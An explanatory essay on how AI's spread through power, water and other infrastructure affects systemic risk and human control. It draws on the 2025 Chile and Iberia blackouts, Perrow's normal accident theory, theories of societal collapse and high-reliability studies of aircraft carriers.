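# Civilisational resilience and the control of complex technology as AI spreads through infrastructure

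## How infrastructure systems depend on one another, and where AI enters them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society, such as power, water, payments, communications and transport. Governments define it similarly. In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 21 applies the term to systems and assets whose loss would significantly affect national security, the economy, public health or safety (OpenMined, *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*). About 80 per cent of the owners and operators are private companies.

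Infrastructure systems depend on one another. Water pumps run on electricity, power stations receive instructions over telecoms links, and card payments need both power and communications. Artificial intelligence (AI) now advises the people who run equipment and sometimes controls it directly. It also writes software and finds security flaws, and its data centres use a great deal of electricity. A few suppliers provide much of this AI. Researchers, operators and regulators disagree about whether societies can still understand, control and repair systems that change this fast.

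### A blackout in Chile

The blackout that struck Chile on 25 February 2025 illustrates most of the terms used in this subject, although AI had no reported part in it. The national grid coordinator and one of the main grid companies both wrote detailed accounts of the event.

At 15:16 that afternoon, a 500-kilovolt line was carrying 1,800 megawatts, mainly solar and wind power, from the north of the country to the south, at about 90 per cent of its capacity. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025) gives the coordinator's account of what happened next. Someone was manually resynchronising a telecoms module in the protection equipment, which disconnects the line when it detects a fault. The work tripped both of the line's circuits. Power shifted to a weaker link, which held for 1.6 seconds before the grid split in two. The centre and south collapsed in about four seconds, and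 the north after about four minutes. The blackout reached 14 of Chile's 16 regions and about 98 per cent of its people. In *Electricity 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated the economic loss at 450 million US dollars.

The protection module is part of what engineers call operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and signals. After the line opened, there was a cascading failure, in which each part that fails causes others to fail. Voltage rose in the north and generators disconnected. Frequency fell in the centre and south, and when it dropped below 47.5 hertz, the point at which the grid code allows power stations to disconnect, more of them did. No operator could have intervened in that time. A system is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step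 in.

The sociologist Charles Perrow described a different property, interactive complexity, in which parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect and cannot readily see. Chile's emergency load-shedding is an example. When grid frequency falls, relays cut off blocks of customers so that the rest can keep their power. Some of those blocks now contain small generators, so cutting them off also removes the power they were producing. Velar reported that the scheme partly failed because of such generators.

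Spain and Portugal had a purer case two months later. Grid operators noticed power oscillating across the European network and damped it with the standard measures, but according to the IEA these also raised the voltage in Iberia. Generators disconnected, the voltage rose further, and the peninsula lost power within seconds. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators.

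Velar drew a simpler lesson from Chile. In simulations, the centre and south kept power if every generator and relay behaved as the grid code requires. In reality, 1,450 megawatts of generation disconnected earlier than expected. On this reading, the cause was non-compliance, which a regulator can correct, rather than complexity. The two readings are hard to separate, because compliance is harder to check on a grid with many small generators.

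Restoring the power was a separate problem. Six days later, Transelec (2025), a large transmission company, described in a letter to the coordinator what had happened at its control building in Santiago. The building housed communications equipment, the exchange for the operators' direct telephone lines and the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition, the screens and links through which operators watch and switch the grid). When the grid failed, the building lost its supply. The backup batteries did not keep it running, and the standby generator did not start because of a fault in its automatic controller. The grid failure therefore left Transelec unable to see the grid when it had to help restart it. This is an example of interdependence, a relation in which two systems each need the other to work.

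Transelec also had a backup SCADA system, but it was in the same building as the main system and relied on the same batteries and generator. This exposed both to a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share something, such as a power supply, a supplier, a model or an update.

Staff started the generator by hand at 15:20, which restored part of the building's supply. They also tried a second control centre at another substation, but a problem with the software's command sequence prevented an immediate restart, and Transelec had to contact the manufacturer in the United States. The SCADA system was back at 17:39, two hours and 23 minutes after the blackout began. Until then, crews at the substations worked the controls on site, and the company kept in touch with the coordinator by mobile and satellite phone. Those crews were a fallback, meaning a tested way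 to keep a service going, often by hand, when the normal system fails. The batteries and the generator were meant to be fallbacks too, and the definition includes the word "tested" because they failed.

Mobile service may also have lasted only a limited time. One internet user in Chile, quoted on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, had normal mobile service for three hours and then only an intermittent connection. The user suspected that the few antennas still working had become overloaded. One person's experience is weak evidence about a national network, but a slower repair at the control building might have left Transelec relying on a mobile network that was itself failing.

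Velar and Transelec disagree about whether the loss of SCADA prolonged the blackout. Velar said that one of the largest transmission companies, a description that fits Transelec, lost its SCADA for three hours and that this delayed recovery. Transelec denied it, saying that its crews had connected several power stations without SCADA and that full restoration came hours after SCADA returned. Both have an interest in the answer, and both may be partly right, because Velar also reported that several black-start plants, which can start without outside supply, had failed to synchronise with the grid.

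The failure of one power line in Chile led to a blackout across nearly the whole country. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one part. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going, recover and adapt. The Chilean grid absorbed the shock badly but recovered fairly well, with 90 per cent of regulated demand back within nine hours. Transelec replaced the faulty batteries two days after the event. Coherent control is the ability of accountable people and institutions to see what a system is doing, decide what it should do and make it happen in time. For over two hours, Transelec could still operate the grid one substation at a time, but could see much less of the grid's state.

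### Four kinds of interdependence

Engineers still classify such links using a scheme that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) proposed in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, after events such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite. Petit and Lewis (2015), in *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies*, stress the scheme's underlying distinction between a dependency, which runs one way, and an interdependency, which runs both ways. On 21 March 2025, a transformer fire at a nearby substation closed London's Heathrow Airport for a day and disrupted about 1,350 flights, by the IEA's count. The airport depended on the grid but not the reverse, so the damage did not spread back to the power system the way it did in Chile.

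Rinaldi and colleagues name four kinds of link between infrastructure systems. Their examples are still the clearest, and Penn State World Campus reprints them for a course on health-care infrastructure.

- Physical: each system needs a material output of the other. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the power station supplies the railway with electricity.
- Cyber: a system's state depends on information that arrives over an information network. A grid that operators run through SCADA is one case.
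- Geographic: one local event can disturb several systems because they stand close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang under the same bridge have no influence on each other, but an explosion on the bridge can cut both.
- Logical: the systems affect each other by some other route, usually human decisions. Cheap petrol sends holidaymakers on to the roads, and the roads jam.

These kinds of dependence overlap. Transelec's control building needed electricity from the grid (physical), and the grid needed signals from the building (cyber). The main and backup systems failed together partly because they shared a site, a geographic weakness within a single company.

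AI adds new links between infrastructure systems. Data centres need power, water and telecoms, and the operators of those services are coming to need AI, so the dependencies run both ways (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, *Load-Bearing*, 2026). The logical links are easier to overlook. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the security company Dragos, asks what an operator would do if an AI product and its data vanished overnight because the vendor had gone bankrupt or a competitor had bought it. A change in investor sentiment could therefore affect a wind farm or a pumping station through a supply contract, without any equipment failing, and few engineering drawings would show the connection.

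### Four roles for AI

AI touches infrastructure in four quite different capacities, and arguments about "AI in infrastructure" often go wrong by mixing them up.

AI can operate equipment or advise the people who do. For instance, Robert Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone images and so decide where trees need cutting back from its lines. One wrong answer there would have modest consequences, with a crew making a needless trip or a branch staying in place until the next inspection. An error by an AI system that opened breakers would be more serious.

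AI can write and change software, including the software that runs infrastructure. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories. That was more than a year and a half ago, and coding models have improved a great deal since. His estimate also covers only Microsoft's own code. Other companies' systems depend on much of that code, but the estimate does not show how much of the code in a substation or a waterworks came from a model. This role is the least visible of the four, because an operator can ban AI from the control room and still install an update that an AI system wrote.

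AI can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found so many bugs that checking them required dedicated work. Anthropic had professional security contractors validate every bug report, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In September, Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said the "Mythos moment" had crystallised the government's work. He said officials were helping to get models deployed across infrastructure sectors as fast as possible so that operators could secure their systems (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

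When a security flaw is discovered, a defender has to write a patch, which is a software change that repairs the flaw, then test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that was missed. The number of patches is also rising. Old equipment is even more exposed if its maker has stopped issuing patches, and Cairncross called for incentives to replace it. Cairncross also told chief executives to keep track of which AI agents run in their systems and supply chains and what each has permission to access. An AI tool that an operator uses to find weaknesses also needs access to the system, and the operator has to guard that access.

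Finally, AI is itself a large load on the power grid. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that world demand from data centres would grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent of capacity by then. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid, expects new data centres to help push up peak demand by 24 per cent, according to headlines in Utility Dive's *Reliability*, and has issued an alert about data centres that suddenly drop off the grid. By mid-October 2026, NERC had drafted standards for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, but these still needed approval from its board and federal regulators (Utility Dive,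 *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards*, 2026).

AI's roles as an adviser to the grid and as a load on it reinforce each other. Data centres are queuing for connections, so grid companies have turned to AI to work through the queue, which in turn helps connect the data centres that run AI. Rod Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room for large customers in New York.

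### How far AI has moved from advice to control

Connection planning is the most cautious use of AI in the grid, because engineers have months to review a study and a mistake in it harms nobody until someone builds on it. Demand forecasts and maintenance priorities leave hours or days for review. Other tools support operators in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy is funding such tools under its Genesis Mission. In the least cautious use, the AI system sends commands itself, with or without a person watching.

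The evidence suggests that electricity utilities are mostly cautious in their use of AI. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, lists customer service, inspections, mapping and the early detection of equipment problems among its uses of AI, none of which involves controlling circuit breakers.

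Some operators do let AI control equipment directly, though. Lee wrote in early 2026 that early adopters were putting AI controllers straight into operations, and described "some early deployments" of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee gave no count, but Dragos sells monitoring for this kind of equipment, which gives Lee a commercial reason to make the trend sound large. That Lee still called the deployments early is some evidence that they were few at the time. In September Jonathan Spalter, head of the trade association USTelecom, told Cairncross that the effectiveness of the models embedded in much of US critical infrastructure had risen "to a stunning degree" in six months, but he didn't give a figure either. As recently as 2024, CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* had described operators as seeking to integrate AI.

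New York may provide better numbers. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations and their policies for managing it. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Utilities will also have to report twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) called the rule one of the first of its kind in the country. If so, most US regulators do not yet have a list of where AI is in use, let alone a measure of how much it controls.

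The New York inventories will also have a weakness, because a demand forecast and an automatic valve controller will each count as one use of AI. The commission's order, as quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Readers will learn little from the total unless the commission also sorts the entries by whether a person or a machine takes the final action.

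The same order covers water companies, and their filings should give a first regulatory view of that sector in one state. The most useful official figures for finance are older and come from a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Banks had therefore gone further down the scale than power companies appear to have gone by 2026, though a wrong fraud alert is easier to undo than a wrong switching order. For air traffic, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The guidance reflects what the regulator was ready to assess and does not measure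 what control centres use.

Even an accurate inventory of AI tools would not show how much control operators have over decisions. In HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the security analyst Anna Corsaro argues that a tool which begins by making recommendations can become the de facto decision-maker as operators grow used to it, without anyone deciding that it should. Corsaro offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. An operator who accepts every recommendation within ten seconds is not exercising much control. This suggests that regulators should ask how often operators reject the tool's advice, how long they have to consider it, and whether they have other information to judge it by.

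### The claim under examination

The following sections test the claim that AI in infrastructure concentrates both capability and systemic risk, in the sense that many users depend on a few suppliers of models, chips or cloud computing. The argument is that the most capable models are very expensive to build, so few companies build them, and as operators in many sectors adopt those models, the ability to run and repair infrastructure becomes concentrated in the same few companies. A flaw, an outage or a change of terms at one supplier can then affect all of its customers at once, and where systems are tightly coupled, a shared error may spread before anyone corrects it. Because of this sort of dependence, ARI argues that governments should designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. Schön and colleagues also hold that the dominance of a few frontier models amplifies systemic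 risk, but they study environmental harm, and their literature review and six interviews were not meant to measure the effect.

Each step of this argument can fail. Many of the uses described above, such as analysing drone images or forecasting demand, do not require a frontier model, and a utility can buy a suitable system from a specialist or build its own. A shared model that only advises may give fifty utilities wrong advice on the same morning and do no more than confuse their engineers. Widespread use of a capable model might also lower the risk of collapse by more than the shared dependence raises it, for example by finding dead batteries in a control building before a blackout.

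There are four competing views on the control of complex infrastructure. Writers in Perrow's tradition hold that systems can become too complex to control fully, so some large failures will happen however hard people try to prevent them. Researchers who study organisations with long safety records answer that people can run complex systems safely if they train, watch for small errors and keep some slack. Others think that infrastructure is already too intricate for people to manage without AI. A fourth group worries less about accidents than about power, and fears that dependence on AI shifts control from the public to the companies that supply it.

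Much of their disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Does connecting systems to one another make large failures more likely?
- Do AI models and cloud providers that many operators share fail for all of them together?
- Is software changing faster than anyone can test it?
- Can people still take over when automation fails?
- Can public authorities see the risk and act on it in time?

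## The view that complexity outruns control

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water, and more than half of its core melted. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who described interactive complexity, advised the presidential commission on the accident. Most investigators looked for mistakes that better training or equipment would prevent, but Perrow argued that the design of some systems makes a serious accident inevitable sooner or later, however well people manage them. His argument, which he developed in *Normal Accidents* (1984), is now known as normal accident theory. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he thought them rare.

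### What happened at Three Mile Island

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces the accident through a series of small faults. A faulty valve let water into the equipment that purified the plant's feedwater, which probably started the trouble. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so coolant drained away. The control room indicator showed this valve as closed because it registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Two other valves, which staff had closed for a routine test, were still shut.

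The operators then saw readings that seemed to contradict each other. Pressure was falling in the reactor core but rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. No gauge showed how much water covered the core. Emergency pumps were forcing water in, and the operators feared that the pressuriser would fill completely, which can damage the plant. They cut the pumps back to about half, as they had been trained to do, and this left the core with too little water. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. At one point the computer's printout of plant data was an hour and a half behind.

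About twenty years later, in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone, but nobody had foreseen how the four would interact. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

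In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the pumps. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn other plants. The memo circulated within the company for months, and other plants received it only after Three Mile Island. The presidential commission saw this as a failure of communication. Perrow replied that US plants filed about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and that only hindsight showed which ones mattered.

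Some of the company's experts had also feared that keeping the pumps on would cause the damage operators were trying to avoid. The new instructions did prove dangerous when staff at another plant followed them several months later, and the industry went back to instructions closer to the old ones. This is perhaps the best evidence for Perrow's view, because a rule that would have prevented one accident helped to cause trouble elsewhere, and operators often have to act before they can tell which kind of accident they are in.

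### Coupling, interaction and the problem of command

Perrow generalised from cases like this using two variables: how a system's parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a complex system, parts sit close together, share components and feed back on one another, and operators get only indirect information about them. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a link of this kind. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait or change order, and designers have to provide any spare capacity in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise.

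| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which are in the top right corner of Perrow's chart. A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why it failed. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but there is enough slack that someone else can take the class if a teacher is absent. Perrow also put power grids among the tightly coupled systems, although in 1981 he had called electricity distribution "fairly benign".

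Systems can move around the chart. Perrow noted that the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine it replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. He wrote that almost all systems that began in the dangerous corner had moved out of it. His theory is therefore less fatalistic than its reputation.

Systems whose faults both spread quickly and interact in unexpected ways need two conflicting kinds of control. To stop a fault from spreading, someone at the centre has to give orders at once, because only the centre can see the whole system. But when small faults interact unexpectedly, the people beside the equipment need the freedom to act, because only they can work out what is happening. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised, and found that managers usually erred towards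 centralisation. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which have long safety records, think that organisations can combine the two with the right culture and training.

The balance can also change during a single event. Chile's grid collapsed too fast for central or local staff to intervene, but it recovered slowly enough for local crews to help.

### Why safety devices can add to the danger

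The usual response to an accident is to add an alarm, a sensor or a backup, but each is a new part that can fail or affect the parts around it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown in 1986. Chile's load-shedding relays similarly defeated part of their own purpose.

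Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers, accept this argument but think Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic. They say he considered only redundancy, which is among the least effective engineering remedies. Designers can also remove a hazard, use a safer material or cut unnecessary complexity. They can even limit the harm from accidents that nobody has foreseen. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing every way it might sink. This is a fair correction, although Perrow also recommended simpler and looser designs.

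In the last chapter of the book, Perrow weighed the number of people an accident could harm against the cost of doing without the technology. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted marine transport and recombinant DNA research, and tolerated chemical plants, airliners, air traffic control and mining, with improvements. CAIDA's *normal accidents*, a page from an internet research centre, reprints the closing lines, in which Perrow's advice on the worst cases is "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities". He later softened a little on nuclear power, allowing in the encyclopedia entry that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

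### Can anyone measure complexity before an accident?

It is easy to call a system complex once it has failed. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins objected that the concepts in Perrow's theory are ill-defined, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that it is of little use to policymakers. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) quotes Hopkins's further complaint about "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling".

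Perrow's own writing partly supports this. In 1981 he used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. He later put them on separate axes of his chart, but Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, which would mean that the axes are not independent.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, went further and denied that Perrow's theory fits its main example, Three Mile Island. He blamed the accident on management failures, and the facts in Perrow's account mostly support that explanation. Perrow held that in the purest normal accident nobody does anything seriously wrong. At Three Mile Island, however, three backup pumps had been out of service for two weeks in violation of federal rules. The type of relief valve that stuck had failed at least 11 times at other plants. An engineer at another utility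 had described the likely course of such an accident in a report that reached the regulator in 1977. Perrow himself conceded that people at the company "did not appear to have tried very hard" to prevent accidents. He still claimed that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had tried hard, but a single case cannot establish that.

The best reply to Hopkins is to measure complexity independently of the accident record, then compare the two. Frederick Wolf did this for oil refineries. As Sammarco describes it, Wolf modelled each refinery as a set of processing units, pipes and connection points to estimate how many states the plant could be in. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf reported on 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a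 statistically significant link (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and its record of accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling can result from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

Wolf's work shows that these things can be measured, at least in one industry, but it is weaker support for normal accident theory itself. A refinery with more pipes has more places to leak, so size alone could explain part of the pattern, and a leak from one corroded pipe is not a normal accident.

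Sammarco tried something similar with software. Thirty-two people operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, and rated the more complex one less predictable, observable and usable. Of 15 structural measures, such as the number of independent paths through the system's requirements, five correlated with the ratings. Engineers can calculate such measures from a specification before anyone builds the system, which is needed to meet Hopkins's objection. But the experiment recorded people's impressions of a lighting system, not accidents, and an index designed for refineries will not transfer directly to a power grid.

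### How well the theory fits AI

Several writers have placed AI among the complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow considered prone to accidents. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, gave two technical reasons. Many AI systems are opaque, so operators may be unable to find the source of an error or even recognise a near miss. Many also act very quickly within networks, so an error can spread before anyone stops it. Extra monitors and automatic tripwires may not help, because they can fail unnoticed and encourage people to trust the system too much. Maas added that developers and operators have goals besides safety, and that competition pushes them to deploy systems early. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents.

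Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added AI to the chart. They judged the AI of the time to be complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, and they expected this to change. For example, older machine translation programs worked in separate steps, each with its own checks, whereas a single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. They also proposed two more variables, availability and incompleteness, because AI models are much easier to obtain than nuclear reactors and work only up to a certain level of accuracy.

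AI fits Perrow's chart less well than these arguments suggest, because opacity is not the same as interactive complexity. Perrow was concerned with separate parts of a system that affect one another unexpectedly. The 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, which Bianchi and colleagues cite as a sign of complexity, are not parts in that sense. If a utility uses an opaque model to forecast tomorrow's demand and an engineer reviews the forecast, the process around the model is fairly linear and has plenty of slack. If the same forecast went straight to a program that switched generators on and off, while other companies' programs reacted to the result, the installation would belong in the top right corner of the chart. The chart can therefore classify particular uses of AI, but not AI in general. Maas allows for this, noting that people have time to catch errors when slow human organisations act on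 a model's output, as in criminal sentencing.

The incidents that Bianchi and colleagues list are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. An automated system in India denied food rations to an applicant, who then starved. A translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them", which got an innocent man into trouble. Each incident seems to have involved one wrong output, which Perrow would have called a component failure. Bianchi and colleagues also write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. But Perrow blamed Chernobyl on large, avoidable mistakes and did not count it as a normal accident.

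However, AI may extend Perrow's theory in one respect. Perrow's accidents start with several failures, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies safety engineering to AI, stresses that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. The damping measures that contributed to the Iberian blackout come close to being an example. Two AI controllers that each responded sensibly to the same signal could have a similar effect, even though neither had failed.

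The forecast of tighter coupling also looks reasonable. Bianchi and colleagues submitted their essay in September 2022, and the early deployments of AI agents that Lee described in 2026 are a step towards such coupling. Maas thought critical infrastructure might be safer than warfare because everyone involved wants it to work reliably. Perrow would have been less confident, because he saw privatised operators under competitive pressure to run their systems "hotter, faster, bigger".

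### From single systems to whole societies

Perrow was cautious about applying his theory to a whole society. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers would misread the new date and that the failures would spread. Extensive repairs prevented most of the trouble. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world is "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

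The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued more broadly in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding complexity, in the form of officials, specialists, rules and equipment, all of which take labour and energy to maintain. In his account, the first additions bring large benefits because people try the easiest solutions first, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society has little in reserve for the next shock, and some of its members may be better off with a simpler way of life. He defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity. Tainter worries that complexity takes too many resources to maintain, whereas Perrow worries that it becomes too hard to understand. Both problems can occur in a network that costs more to maintain each year, if its owners save money by removing its slack.

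New technology might let societies escape this trap, but only if innovation does not itself suffer from diminishing returns. Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) tested this with US patent records in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*. *The End of Invention?*, Gilbert's Utah State University article about Tainter's research, describes a database of three million patents. In the mid-1970s, applications commonly came from one person or a small group. Since then, the average team has grown much larger, and the number of patents per inventor has dropped steeply. Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky concluded in a companion chapter, *Productivity of Invention*, that the usual optimism about innovation "may be unwarranted".

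These two trends are partly the same, because when two people sign a patent instead of one, patents per inventor fall by half unless each inventor signs more of them. Patents are also a doubtful measure of innovation. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024), US inventors received 50 per cent more patents per head in the 2000s than in the 1950s, while productivity growth was about half as high. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* reports that annual patent awards rose almost sixfold between 1984 and 2015, again without faster productivity growth.

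Research that does not rely on patents gives Tainter better support. In *Big ideas are getting harder to find*, SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, describes work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that the number of Americans in research and development had risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while the productivity of each had fallen. They estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth per person constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). They accept that there may be other explanations, such as a shift towards research that protects companies from competition.

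Even so, diminishing returns can still be positive, and none of these figures shows that complexity as a whole no longer brings a net benefit. Tainter qualified his forecast with "barring unforeseen developments", and the patent study and Bloom's work both predate AI systems that can do much of a researcher's job.

Luke Kemp, who studies global risk, offers a rival explanation of collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), drawing on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over the past 5,000 years. His "Goliaths" are large hierarchies in which a small elite dominates and extracts wealth from everyone else. Open Forum's *Goliath's curse* summarises the central claim, that inequality is a prime driver of collapse. In a review of the book, Ikenberry (2026) writes that the common factors Kemp found also include territorial overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.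 Complexity still has a place in this account, and Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* mentions it, along with autocracy, as an apparent strength that conceals weaknesses.

The two explanations lead to different advice about infrastructure. If Tainter is right, an ageing grid decays because each round of spending achieves less. If Kemp is right, it decays because the people who control the money do not suffer most when the power fails, and a simpler grid under the same owners might decay as well. Historical evidence may not show which explanation is right, because large and complex states have usually been unequal too.

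One of Perrow's examples fits Kemp better than Tainter. A large reinsurance company found that it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by assessing property, so it employed more traders and fewer inspectors. It then took on riskier properties. The company still made money, but the public suffered more fires and explosions.

### Simplify, decouple, add slack or refrain

Perrow's remedies address the design of risky systems and the incentives of their owners. The cheapest is to remove unnecessary connections. For example, he saw no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear reactors, where a power failure or a fault in the plant could trigger an accident in the pools.

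Where a connection is useful, designers can loosen it. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car controlled through a language model should ask the driver to confirm each operation. By Perrow's reasoning, though, a confirmation screen adds another part to the system, and a driver who taps it out of habit gains no protection. Maas proposes limiting a system's speed or autonomy when it operates outside its intended environment, and encouraging a variety of AI designs so that a single fault does not affect them all.

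Slack is harder to defend, because it costs money every year and is rarely needed. Perrow noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Dulac and colleagues argue that engineers can inform such a choice but cannot settle it, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Perrow proposed making the owners of risky systems pay for their accidents, which would give them a reason to keep some slack.

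The last option is not to build the system. Bianchi and colleagues rule this out for AI as a whole because they think economic development now depends on it too heavily. But an operator usually faces a smaller decision. A grid company, for example, can use a model to plan maintenance without connecting it to the circuit breakers. Perrow's chart is most useful for choices like this, which depend on how quickly an error could spread, whether anyone understands all the links it could travel along, and how many people it could harm. If the risk is high and no redesign reduces it, he would advise leaving that connection out.

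## The view that complex systems can be run safely

Some organisations do complicated, dangerous work every day and hardly ever have a serious accident. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how in 1984, the year Perrow published *Normal Accidents*. They studied air traffic control, grid management at the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Since then, safety engineers have argued that better design can prevent many accidents that Perrow thought inevitable, and some AI researchers hope that societies can adapt to the failures that remain.

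### Flight operations at sea

The aircraft carrier was the hardest of the three cases. Jets take off and land in quick succession on one short runway that moves with the sea, close to fuel and live weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, observed these operations on two ships under four captains. They had expected the crew to follow written procedures for everything. Much of the crew was young and inexperienced, half the officers left each year, and almost everyone aboard had been replaced after about forty months.

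The crew's procedure for catching landing jets shows how they avoided errors. A cable catches the jet's tailhook, and an "arresting engine" below deck absorbs the pull. The crew has to adjust four of these engines to the weight of each aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, and one that is too light can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so they can all make the same error only if the tower gives the wrong order. Two stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people listen in, mostly for anything that sounds wrong.

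The *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987. Its arresting gear had been set about a million times by then, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. Veterans guessed that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and his co-authors put the rate at about one in a million settings. They were guests of the Navy and wrote for its journal, so these figures depend on the Navy's records and the recollections of its veterans.

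Any sailor on deck who saw a danger, even the lowest-ranking, had a duty to halt flight operations without asking a superior. Officers might question the decision later, but they did not punish a mistaken halt, and they often praised a correct one in public. Constant turnover also helped, because nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. New officers questioned old habits, and many people could do a colleague's work in an emergency.

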